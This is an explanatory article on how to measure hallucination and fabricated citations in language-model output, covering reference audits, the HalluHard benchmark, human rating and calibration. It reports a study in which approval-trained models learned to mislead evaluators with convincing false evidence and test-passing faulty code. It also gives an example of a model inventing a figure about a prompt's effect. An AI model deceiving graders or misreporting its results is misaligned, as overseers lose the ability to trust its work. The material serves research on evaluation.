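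İlter's paper corrects its first version, which reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of citations in the same survey papers did not lead to a source. The software had read the references from PDF files, where spaces often go missing. It sometimes joined a DOI to the text after it, failed to find the resulting code and recorded the identifier as invented. It also treated fragments of tables as references.

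Of the 939 citations that the first version flagged, 652 were real works that the new software could verify, and 208 matched no reference in the papers. None was a fabrication. The corrected audit found 13 fabricated references among the 9,012 that it could check, or 0.14%. Nine of the 13 were in papers from which the first version had extracted no citations.

Some real works are also missing from the databases. In the corrected audit, İlter found 19 such works by hand, along with 79 blog posts, theses, technical reports and similar items that the software had misclassified as ordinary scholarly references. A prompt that leads a model to cite more of this material could appear to increase fabrication.

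Formatting can have the opposite effect. Suppose 5% of references are fabricated with both prompts, and the look-up detects all of them. With the baseline prompt, it also wrongly flags 17% of the real references because it misreads their identifiers. The test prompt asks for each DOI on a separate line, which cuts these false alarms to 2%. The measured fabrication rate falls from 21% to 7%, although the true rate is still 5%.

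### Invented works that look real

A working DOI is weak evidence that a reference is real. Linardon and colleagues found that 33 of the references GPT-4o fabricated came with a DOI, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. A program that checked only whether the DOI worked would have accepted those 21 references.

Comparing the title catches most of these, but some fabrications are less crude. Nine of İlter's 13 were what the paper calls chimeric references, which combine parts of real publications into one that doesn't exist. One had the correct identifier for a real paper, *Self-Refine*, but added "with GPT-4" to the title and listed invented authors. The first automatic search classed eight of the 13 fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Only five of the 49 references it reported as not found or mismatched were fabrications.

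After a pilot, İlter required each substantive word of the cited title to have a close counterpart in the database record, because nearly identical titles can differ in the one word that matters. A looser rule would have accepted more of the chimeras, and a stricter one would have rejected more real papers whose titles had changed between versions. But İlter compared authors only when the title or identifier had failed to match. A real title with invented authors would have passed, so some of the references the software verified may be bad.

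The databases contain errors too. One survey credited a *Nature* feature to "Jo, A.", apparently because automated software had picked up part of the illustrator's name. Google Scholar also includes entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, so a fabricated reference can get an entry once a published paper cites it. A grader who finds only such an entry still needs other evidence that the work exists.

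### Fabricated references under different prompts

In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six short literature reviews on mental health. For each of three disorders, they requested a general overview and a specialized review of digital treatments. Depression has by far the largest research literature of the three, and body dysmorphic disorder has the smallest. The table shows how many references were fabricated.

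| Disorder | General review | Digital treatments | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 6% |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 28% |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 29% |

Of the 176 references, 35 (20%) were fabricated. Another 64 were real but had at least one wrong detail, most often the DOI. The failure rate is therefore 20% if references only have to exist and 56% if their details must also be right. Neither figure measures whether the sources supported the text.

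The difference between disorders was statistically significant ($P=0.001$), but the test treated all 176 references as independent, even though they came from only six answers. If references in the same answer had a correlation of 0.1, the effective sample would be about a quarter as large, and $P$ would rise to nearly 0.2. Six answers are weak evidence that models invent more references on less familiar topics, though that is plausible. They are even weaker evidence for an effect of specificity, which went in opposite directions for binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder.

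Linardon and colleagues also describe an earlier study of Google's Bard in which none of ten references on a broad topic was accurate, while all five on a narrower topic led to real papers but listed the wrong authors. This pattern is the reverse of the binge eating result, and the sample was even smaller.

All six GPT-4o prompts asked for at least 20 references. There were only about a dozen trials of digital treatments for binge eating disorder and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder, so the minimum may have encouraged fabrication. A prompt without the minimum would be simple to test. Linardon and colleagues wanted to study ordinary requests, so they left out techniques such as chain-of-thought and did not test any instruction not to invent sources.

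The choice of topic can still affect the results when testing such an instruction. If a team tried its baseline prompt on binge eating and its test prompt on depression, fabrication might fall from 28% to 6%, a relative reduction of 79%, even if the wording made no difference. Comparing a new prompt with a published rate is no safer. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, list six earlier studies in which between 17% and 94% of the references were fabricated. Linardon and colleagues report that Walters and Wilder's own test on 42 topics found rates of 55% for GPT-3.5 and 18% for GPT-4, so changing the model can also make a large difference.

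### Audits of papers and court filings

Invented references also appear in papers that have passed peer review. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 that the AI detection company GPTZero found in papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers, and 53 of them (about 1%) contained at least one invented reference. Three to five experts had reviewed each of those 53 papers. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined all the papers from three language-processing conferences in 2024 and 2025. Nearly 300 papers had at least one hallucinated reference, and half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

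*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports a similar rise in computing education. At the field's SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number of confirmed hallucinated references went from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. Across all the venues, manual checking confirmed only 30 of the audit's 464 initial candidates. Reporting all 464 as fabrications would have made the problem look about 15 times as large.

*Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one case, two attorneys had to pay more than $110,000 over briefs containing 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

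These counts show that fabricated references occur in real use and get past people whose job is to catch them. They can't show whether any prompt helps, because the auditors don't know what prompts the writers used or how many invented references they removed before submitting. The trend is also weak evidence about how often models invent references. If sixteen times as many filings were written with AI and each was half as likely to include an invented case, the number of affected filings would still rise eightfold.

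### HalluHard

A grader has to read the sources to find out whether they support the text. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) automated this step for long conversations. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, which its website divides into 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After the tested model answers, another model reads the conversation and writes a natural follow-up question. This happens twice, so each conversation has three answers.

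Every question outside coding comes with an instruction to cite sources inline where the answer relies on them. Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three non-coding subjects and sampled up to five cited claims per answer, up to 1,500 per subject. A judge model, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, searched the web for each source and read the full text where it could, including PDFs.

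The judge gave two verdicts on each claim, one on the reference and one on the content. The reference failed if the judge could not find the source or if any stated detail was wrong, so a single verdict covered both the source's existence and the accuracy of its details. The content failed if the source supported only part of the claim. A claim counted as a hallucination if it failed either test. For coding, the judge checked whole answers for nonexistent packages, wrong installation steps and misused functions.

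The table shows the percentage of claims (for coding, answers) that were hallucinated by the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without web search. Both models date from late 2025.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 thinking | GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
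| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Coding | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped a lot on average, but with search GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus did slightly worse on coding. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also report how often the cited source did not exist or was described incorrectly. Subtracting this from the total leaves the claims whose source was real and correctly described but did not fully support them.

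| Model, research questions | Reference failed | Real source, claim not supported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28% | 47% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking, web search | 6% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, web search | 7% | 23% |

With search, GPT-5.2 made far fewer bad references, but almost as many of its claims as before cited a real source that didn't support them. Checking only the references would have given a 77% reduction, while the full check gives 30%. Among claims with a sound reference, search lowered the unsupported share from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Opus.

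A search result can supply a title, authors and a link without the details that a claim needs. Fan and colleagues point out that many research papers are mainly available as PDFs, which the tested models couldn't open from the links they found. Even without search, an instruction to cite only real sources could lead a model to cite real works that don't support its claims. Famous works are probably the easiest for a model to cite correctly, but a famous work on the general subject may not contain the particular claim.

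Part of the drop in failed references may come from the judge. It rejected references too vague to identify. A model that has just found a paper online can give its full details, while a model working from memory might give only an author and a year for the same paper. The judge could also be too strict. It rejected one reference for giving the pages as 637–644 when the article ended on page 645, although the human graders accepted it.

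Still, the judge's verdicts were fairly close to people's. On claims from ten answers to the research questions, it agreed with two human annotators about 88% of the time. On legal cases, a person who reviewed 100 of its verdicts agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content, though checking verdicts already made tends to raise agreement. Errors of this size could easily hide or create a difference of a few points, but they are unlikely to explain Opus's drop from 84% to 30%.

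Hallucination rates rose over the three turns in the subjects that required citations, and models often repeated their own incorrect references. Of the 166 incorrect references GPT-5.2 gave in its first answers to research questions, 34 appeared again later. A prompt that prevents an early mistake could therefore help more in a long conversation than a single-question test would show.

Fan and colleagues also asked short questions about real but obscure papers and artworks, and about ones that don't exist. The models declined more often when the item was invented and guessed more often when it was real but obscure. Counting how often a model declines to describe a made-up paper may therefore overstate how well it handles obscure real ones.

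HalluHard gave every model the same instruction to cite sources, so it measures the effect of search but not the effect of the instruction. Testing the instruction would require answers written without it and a grader that could check their claims without relying on citations.

### When fewer citations look like better ones

A model can invent fewer references by citing less. For example, it might make the same 20 claims with both prompts but cite fewer sources with the test prompt, which tells it to cite a source only when it is certain the source exists.

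| | Baseline prompt | Test prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a citation | 20 | 8 |
| Invented sources | 5 | 1 |
| Real sources that don't support the claim | 6 | 2 |
| Sources that support the claim | 9 | 5 |
| Claims without a citation | 0 | 12 |

Invented sources fall by 80%, and the share of citations that support their claim rises from 45% to 63%. But the share of all claims with a supporting source falls from 45% to 25%. If the wording of the 20 claims is unchanged, the same number are false. The test prompt may still be worth using, since an invented source can mislead a reader into trusting a claim, but it has made the answer harder to check.

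HalluHard samples up to five claims per answer, which keeps long and short answers comparable, but some false statements still never enter the score. In the legal test, the software that picks out claims skips any without a citation, so a false statement with no source isn't counted. The prompts for research and medicine are similar. The judge is also instructed to record no hallucination when it can't open the pages it needs, for example because of a paywall or a "page not found" error. A prompt that led a model to cite more paywalled articles could therefore lower its measured hallucination rate. An invented web address could also go uncounted, because it can produce the same error as a page that has moved.

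Reporting the number of citations beside the error rate makes it easier to spot when the rate fell only because the model cited less. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate fell from 46.4% with no reasoning to 25.7% with high reasoning effort. The number of different sources it cited rose from 647 to 920, so citing less can't explain the improvement.

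## Grading by people

Researchers checked FActScore, SAFE and the HalluHard judge against human labels, because an automatic grader can't verify its own verdicts. Comparing several automatic graders doesn't show which is right either. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), five judge models graded 200 answers about dental hygiene from each of two models. By GPT-6.1 Sol's grades, one model hallucinated 17.5 percentage points more often than the other. The other four judges' grades put the gap at 1 to 3.5 points, which could be chance. GPT-6.1 Sol also flagged 39 answers that no other judge did. Those could be real errors or false alarms, and only someone who knows the right answers can tell which.

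Human labels are a good standard only if the raters can find the errors, which takes knowledge of the subject, time, and access to sources. Written rules and a second, independent rater help keep the labels consistent. Hiding which prompt produced each answer keeps the raters' expectations from influencing the labels.

### How many errors a single reader finds

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) measured how much one reader misses. Medical professionals, medical students and AI researchers read chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections, and marked the sections that contained factual errors. GPT-5 graded the same sections. Medical experts and fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections, and the earlier graders had disagreed about nearly all of them.

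A single first reader caught only about 20% of the errors the reviewers confirmed. GPT-5 caught 71% of those the experts confirmed and 80% of those the fact-checkers confirmed. These figures overstate GPT-5's performance, because its flags helped decide which sections were reviewed, and the reviewers read its comments. New runs of GPT-5 caught fewer errors, but still far more than a single reader.

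Careful people also caught errors that the judge missed. In 173 of the 834 sections, the medical experts found an error that GPT-5 had not flagged. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which covers teams of AI agents doing industrial tasks, a judge missed 12 hallucinations that people caught and wrongly flagged 36 runs that had none. It caught 92% of the hallucinated runs but would have overstated their number by about 16%.

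Incomplete human labels can make a good automatic grader look useless. If Cecil and Freedman had kept only the sections that all the first readers agreed on, their standard would have listed six errors, and 2% of GPT-5's flags would have counted as correct. When they included the experts' reviews, 90% of the flags counted as correct.

The first readers also rated each answer as a whole. Among short answers in which every section contained an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate". Raters who have to mark particular passages or claims are less likely to base their judgment on a good general impression.

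In 12% of their judgements, even the experts said they would need more research to decide. Extra time doesn't help much unless the rater uses it to check. In an older experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), the time people spent barely correlated with their accuracy ($r=0.10$).

### Cohen's kappa

When two people grade the same answers independently, the obvious measure is the share of answers on which they agree. But if hallucination is rare, two raters who mark nearly everything "sound" will agree most of the time without finding the same errors. Cohen's kappa allows for this. Suppose raters A and B grade 100 answers:

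| | B: hallucinated | B: sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hallucinated | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| A: sound | 10 | 65 | 75 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 85 answers, so the observed agreement is $p_o=0.85$. If A flagged 25% of answers at random and B flagged 30% at random, they would both flag $0.25\times0.30=7.5\%$ and both pass $0.75\times0.70=52.5\%$, so the agreement expected by chance is $p_e=0.60$. Kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the raters achieve:

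$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.85-0.60}{1-0.60}\approx0.63.$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If only one answer had been flagged by both raters, with seven others flagged by A alone and eight by B alone, they would still have agreed on 85 answers, but kappa would be about 0.04. Cecil and Freedman's first readers similarly agreed 85% of the time but scored only 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that allows for more than two raters.

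Kappa depends on how common hallucination is as well as on how good the raters are. Take two raters who each have a detection rate of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05, and who make their mistakes independently. If 40% of answers are hallucinated, their kappa is about 0.73. If a better prompt cuts this to 5%, kappa falls to about 0.41, although the raters are just as accurate as before. A lower kappa on the test prompt's answers is therefore weak evidence that people found them harder to grade. (Some studies also report Gwet's AC1 or AC2, which are less sensitive to this.)

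A high kappa doesn't prove that the labels are right, because two raters who fall for the same confident sentence will agree about it.

Annotators agree most when the task leaves little to judgement. In *Halluscoring 2026* (2026), two annotators worked from verified answers, supporting evidence and a fixed protocol, and their kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of 17 models. Kappa was 0.81 in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), where annotators sometimes had to look for outside evidence.

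### Writing the rubric

A rubric is a written set of rules that raters follow. Suppose a drug was approved in 1996 and the model writes, "I think it was approved in 1998." Under the *Halluscoring* rules, this is an error but not a hallucination, because the model expressed uncertainty. A different rubric might count any false date as a hallucination. If a test prompt only added "I think" to every false statement, the hallucination rate would fall to zero under the *Halluscoring* rules and stay the same under the other rubric. Either rule is defensible, but if the rubric doesn't cover hedging, raters will each have to make up their own rule, and a prompt that encourages hedging will produce many answers that require one.

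Rubrics also need rules for true details that the reference doesn't mention, for claims that nobody can verify, and for sources that contradict each other.

Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, show how much the wording of a rubric can affect agreement between graders. They trained a model to read another model's internal activity and list the instructions it was following. A listed instruction counted as hallucinated if nothing in the prompt, the context or the response supported it. Two people who labelled these lists at first reached a kappa of only 0.53. After the researchers revised the rubric to separate unsupported additions from acceptable paraphrases, implied constraints and small differences in wording, kappa rose to 0.75 on a new batch.

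The two people then settled their remaining disagreements, and the researchers compared a judge model's labels with the agreed ones. The judge's kappa was 0.44, and it rose to 0.71 after the researchers told the judge more explicitly to penalize unsupported goals, prohibitions, changes of scope and added conditions.

Both gains may be somewhat smaller than they look. The second batch graded by people had 18 lists with 113 items, so the margin of error on its kappa is at least 0.12. That batch may also have been easier, or the raters more practised. The researchers also appear to have tested the judge's revised prompt on the same items that had exposed its faults, and fresh items would be a fairer test. But the raters' original disagreement came at least partly from unclear rules, which are cheaper to fix than a shortage of experts. *Thomson* (2026) recommends checking a draft rubric for common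 gaps before any expert uses it, because experts' time is expensive.

### Hiding the prompt from the raters

A rater who knows that an answer came from the "anti-hallucination" prompt may look less carefully for errors. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that cues about the source of an argument biased people's judgements of its reasoning more than they biased language models' judgements. The remedy is to shuffle the answers from both prompts and remove anything that identifies the prompt.

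Raters also should not see other graders' verdicts until they have given their own. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, re-examined 141 news summaries on which GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the original human labels had not all agreed. When both models contradicted the original label, the new adjudicators sided with the models 71% of the time on one dataset and 87% on the other. The original labels may have been poor, but the adjudicators were two of the researchers, and they could see the models' reasons, which could have persuaded them. A blind second reading would have distinguished between these explanations.

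### Tone and length

Graders who aren't told which prompt produced an answer can still see the prompt's effect on the writing. The most relevant experiment, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), used models that are now very old. The researchers instructed five models to write assertively or cautiously, and crowd workers who did not see the instructions marked factual errors. The researchers then graded a subset of 300 answers more carefully to estimate the true error rates. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

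| Tone | Errors found by crowd workers | Errors found by the researchers | Crowd workers' detection rate, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |

The last column is the crowd workers' rate divided by the researchers' rate. This calculation assumes that the researchers' labels are correct and that the crowd workers raised no false alarms, so the real detection rates may be lower.

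A team testing the cautious instruction would find 65% more answers with errors if it used the crowd workers' labels, but 38% fewer if it used the researchers' labels. With the assertive instruction, it would find 49% fewer errors using the crowd workers' labels and 21% more using the researchers'. Human graders' error can therefore differ between prompts by enough to reverse a prompt's apparent effect.

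The researchers graded only about 60 answers for each tone, so the differences between tones in their column could be due to chance. They also knew what they were testing. But the gap between them and the crowd workers on ordinary and assertive answers is too large to be due to chance. The crowd workers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but judging by their pay, they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, and they had to look for several other kinds of error in that time.

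The workers' general opinion of an answer also affected their labels. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response to a different request. The workers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although their instructions were to judge the facts separately.

Length has a similar effect on trust. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was right. In one experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and whether it began with words like "I am sure" or "I am not sure". People trusted the hedged explanations less and the long ones more. Long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. If shown one right and one wrong answer, they would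 have rated the right one as more probable about 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers told participants who rated short trivia answers not to look them up, so the results apply to raters without sources.

Newer studies have similar findings, though they mostly measure trust or preference rather than the errors people catch. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, report that people rely most on plain answers, less on emphatic ones, and least on hedged ones. A prompt could therefore make raters more trusting just by removing "I think". The effect varies by language, since bilingual participants were more likely to ignore hedges in Japanese than in English. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators' scores followed fluency more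 than factual accuracy.

One way to reduce these effects is to give raters single claims, rewritten as plain sentences, instead of whole answers. The raters then can't see how long the original answer was or how confident it sounded. A separate label can record whether the model hedged the claim.

Asking people which answer they prefer is a much weaker test, because a prompt can produce answers people prefer without reducing hallucination. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), an average user choosing between two otherwise similar answers picks the one with a perfect accuracy score over one scoring 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had the most weight in people's ratings, although the survey of their priorities did not include it.

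### When models learn to win approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) examined the effects of training a model to earn human approval. The models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program. They were paid more for correct verdicts and did not know whether a response came from before or after the training.

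Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their mistakes harder to catch. These are the evaluators' detection rates on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training:

| Task and training signal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar answers | 59% | 35% |
| Passages, general votes from Chatbot Arena | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 70% | 52% |

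The evaluators used the full three minutes on passage questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers, invented more convincing evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

Suppose the true hallucination rate stayed at 40%, but the share of hallucinations that raters caught fell from 59% to 35%. If they never flagged a correct answer, the measured rate would fall from 23.6% to 14%, an apparent reduction of 41%. Wen and colleagues studied small models from 2023 and changed their weights, so the size of the effect may not carry over to prompts. But choosing among many prompts by hurried raters' approval carries the same risk. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, its wrong answers misled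 people far less often. This suggests choosing prompts with an answer key, or with raters who have time and sources.

### How many answers people can grade

Such careful grading is slow. If checking a short answer against sources takes ten minutes, two raters who each grade the answers to 500 questions under two prompts need about 333 hours in total. With 100 questions, they need about 67 hours. A long answer with 20 claims takes an hour to check at three minutes a claim, so 200 long answers would take two raters 400 hours in total. A small team can therefore grade a few hundred short answers well, or several dozen long ones.

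Responses graded by people are usually too few to measure a small reduction by themselves, but they are enough for a calibration sample, which researchers can use to correct a judge model's results on the rest. Jang, Joshi and Yu (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?*, had a judge model grade the reasoning in 9,600 responses from 16 combinations of models and agent set-ups. Two of the researchers labelled 350 claims and pairs of claims without seeing the judge's verdicts or which system had written them. The judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. But they checked only 150 claims for factuality, about nine per combination, which is too few to show whether the judge made more mistakes on some systems than on others.

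Reusing human labels from an existing benchmark takes less work than labeling new answers. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) reports that it was infeasible to label enough of its own models' answers by hand, so the researchers tested their judge on 1,853 answers that already had human labels from TruthfulQA. The judge agreed with 95.3% of the labels, but the paper notes that this figure is specific to that test. The figure can't show how often the judge errs on answers written under a new prompt.

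Comparing two prompts needs fewer labels than comparing 16 systems. Suppose people grade 100 random answers from each prompt and find 40 hallucinated in each set. If the judge's detection rate fell from 0.9 on one prompt to 0.6 on the other, the difference would be clearly larger than chance would explain, but a fall to 0.8 would not be.

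## Asking the model to assess itself

Careful human grading can take hundreds of hours, while a model can comment on its own answer in seconds. People ask the model how sure it is, ask it to look for errors, let it rewrite the answer, or ask whether a new prompt made it more accurate. Success at one of these tasks doesn't imply success at another. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a Claude model detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% of them when it revised its answers. A second attempt can be right even if the model never identified what was wrong with the first.

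### Asking whether a prompt worked

Suppose someone pastes an anti-hallucination prompt into a chat, asks a dozen questions, and then asks whether the prompt helped. The model replies that the prompt cut hallucinations by about 40%. That figure is itself a fabrication, because the conversation contains no answers from a baseline prompt to compare against, and nobody has graded the answers it does contain. The model can only continue the text with something plausible, and a percentage is a plausible reply to this question.

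Trying both prompts in the same conversation doesn't solve the problem, because the model writes the second set of answers with the first set in its context. A user could instead collect the answers in separate conversations and show the model both sets. The model would then have two sets to compare, but it would be acting as a judge, which the next section covers.

Models' accounts of their own mistakes are also unreliable. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) compares six models' explanations of an error with the models' accuracy and confidence in separate sessions, and finds that the explanations don't always match. It didn't test models' reports about a prompt's effect, which are even harder to get right because they concern many answers instead of one.

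### Stated confidence and calibration

Asking how sure the model is about one answer is more reasonable, because the question and the answer are both in the prompt. Stated confidence is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 8 | 40% |
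| 80% | 30 | 18 | 60% |
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% |

The model's average confidence is 81%, but only 66% of its answers are right, so it is overconfident by 15 points. Researchers often report the expected calibration error, which is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group of answers, weighted by the number of answers in the group. It is also 15 points here, because the model is overconfident in all three groups.

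Even so, the confidence figures are useful for ranking, since answers with higher confidence are right more often. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a useless score, 1 for a perfect one, and 0.68 in the example. Subtracting 15 points from every confidence figure would reduce the calibration error to 5 points but leave the AUROC unchanged.

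The idea that models can partly assess their own knowledge comes from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). When the largest models chose between lettered options, the probability they gave each option was close to how often it was right. For open questions, the researchers put the model's answer back into the prompt and asked whether it was true or false. The probability of "True", called P(True), was well calibrated when the prompt included worked examples, and less so without them. Judging their own answers was harder for the models than judging other text, because they tended to rate their own answers as more plausible.

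These probabilities came from inside the model, while a chatbot user sees only the number the model writes, which can differ from them. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about whether an answer is right, but that the signal behind their stated confidence is almost unrelated to that information.

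### How well current models do

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability of being right. The questions covered spatial puzzles, arithmetic, exact words from books, and facts that the model had no way of knowing, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The last column, calculated from the accuracy, shows what each would have scored by stating its own overall accuracy every time.

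| | Right | Calibration error, in points | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 7 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 9 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 7 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 20 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 34 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 5 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

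The best models were about as good at assessing themselves as the one person tested. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence ratings were no better than giving "69%" for every question, and Flash-Lite's were much worse than a constant. The good results may slightly overstate the models' ability, because a quarter of the questions were unknowable by design and a model could do well on those just by recognizing the type.

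On ordinary trivia, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found that stated confidence was very good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. AUROC was 0.96 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.94 for Claude Sonnet 5, though these figures rest on only nine and eight errors, respectively, in 99 questions. The researchers first had to correct the grading, because the automatic scorer had marked seven right answers wrong, and a confident right answer marked wrong looks like overconfidence.

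Calibration is far worse for small models on hard questions. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), small models answered 16% to 29% of a difficult exam correctly, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Calibration also varies by language. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) finds that stated confidence is about as well calibrated as the models' internal probabilities in English, but clearly worse in African languages, with a calibration error of 56 percentage points.

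The wording of the request also changes the confidence a model reports. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and changed how they asked for confidence, for instance by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. This moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% confidence threshold.

### Revising an answer without outside help

In intrinsic self-correction, the model reviews and rewrites its answer without search results, test results or hints. Several early studies reported large gains from self-correction, but Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of these gains relied on the answer key. A program checked each answer against the key and asked for a revision only if the answer was wrong, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy with and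 without this check.

| | School mathematics | Commonsense questions |
|---|---|---|
| First answer | 75.9% | 75.8% |
| After revision, with the key deciding when to stop | 84.3% | 89.7% |
| After two rounds of revision, without the key | 74.7% | 41.8% |

The commonsense questions have five options each. If the program rejected every wrong answer and the model then guessed at random among the remaining options, two retries would fix half of the errors and bring accuracy to about 88%. The rise to 89.7% is therefore hardly evidence of self-correction.

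When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers without the answer key, its score on commonsense questions fell by almost half. Huang and colleagues suggest that the request for a review led it to switch to other options that also looked relevant. Stronger models' scores changed less. GPT-4-Turbo's score fell from 84% to 83% on 200 of the same questions, a difference that could easily be chance.

A weak initial prompt can also make revision look effective. In an earlier experiment on writing text that had to include certain words, revision raised the score from 44 to 67, but the revision prompt explained the task more fully than the initial prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions into the initial prompt, the first answers scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

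Later results are more favourable, so it's no longer accurate to say that models can't correct their own reasoning. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five newer models on several kinds of task. One was a logic puzzle in which the model has to find true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. A solution is hard to find but easy to check. Revision removed about two thirds of the errors on average, and it never spoiled more than 2.1% of a model's answers.

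Stav and colleagues' expert-level multiple-choice questions are closer to ordinary factual questions, and the gains on them are less reassuring. Revision raised DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy from 13.5% to 20.0%, but only because the model started with far more wrong answers than right ones. It fixed 17% of the wrong answers and made 63% of the right ones wrong. At those rates, a model that started with 80% right would end with 33%, though such a model would presumably change fewer answers. The revised answers also took three passes of computation instead of one, so part of the gain may come from the extra computation.

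Many hallucinations are more like the expert questions than the puzzles, because rereading a wrong birthday doesn't reveal the right one. A model may flag a possible error and still be unable to fix it. According to *Detection Without Correction* (2026), when a review pass flagged an answer, the model miscorrected it between 53% and 94% of the time. Better models don't necessarily fix a larger share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, the most accurate model was right 94% of the time but corrected only 17% of its mistakes, perhaps because the ones it still made were the hardest. When the model can't check a flagged fact, declining to answer may be safer than rewriting.

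### The same error as someone else's

Models might overlook their errors because they tend to go along with what they have already written. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested this by placing the same wrong statement, such as "the answer to 1 + 1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. The blind spot is

$$1-\frac{\text{accuracy when the error is the model's}}{\text{accuracy when the error is the user's}}.$$

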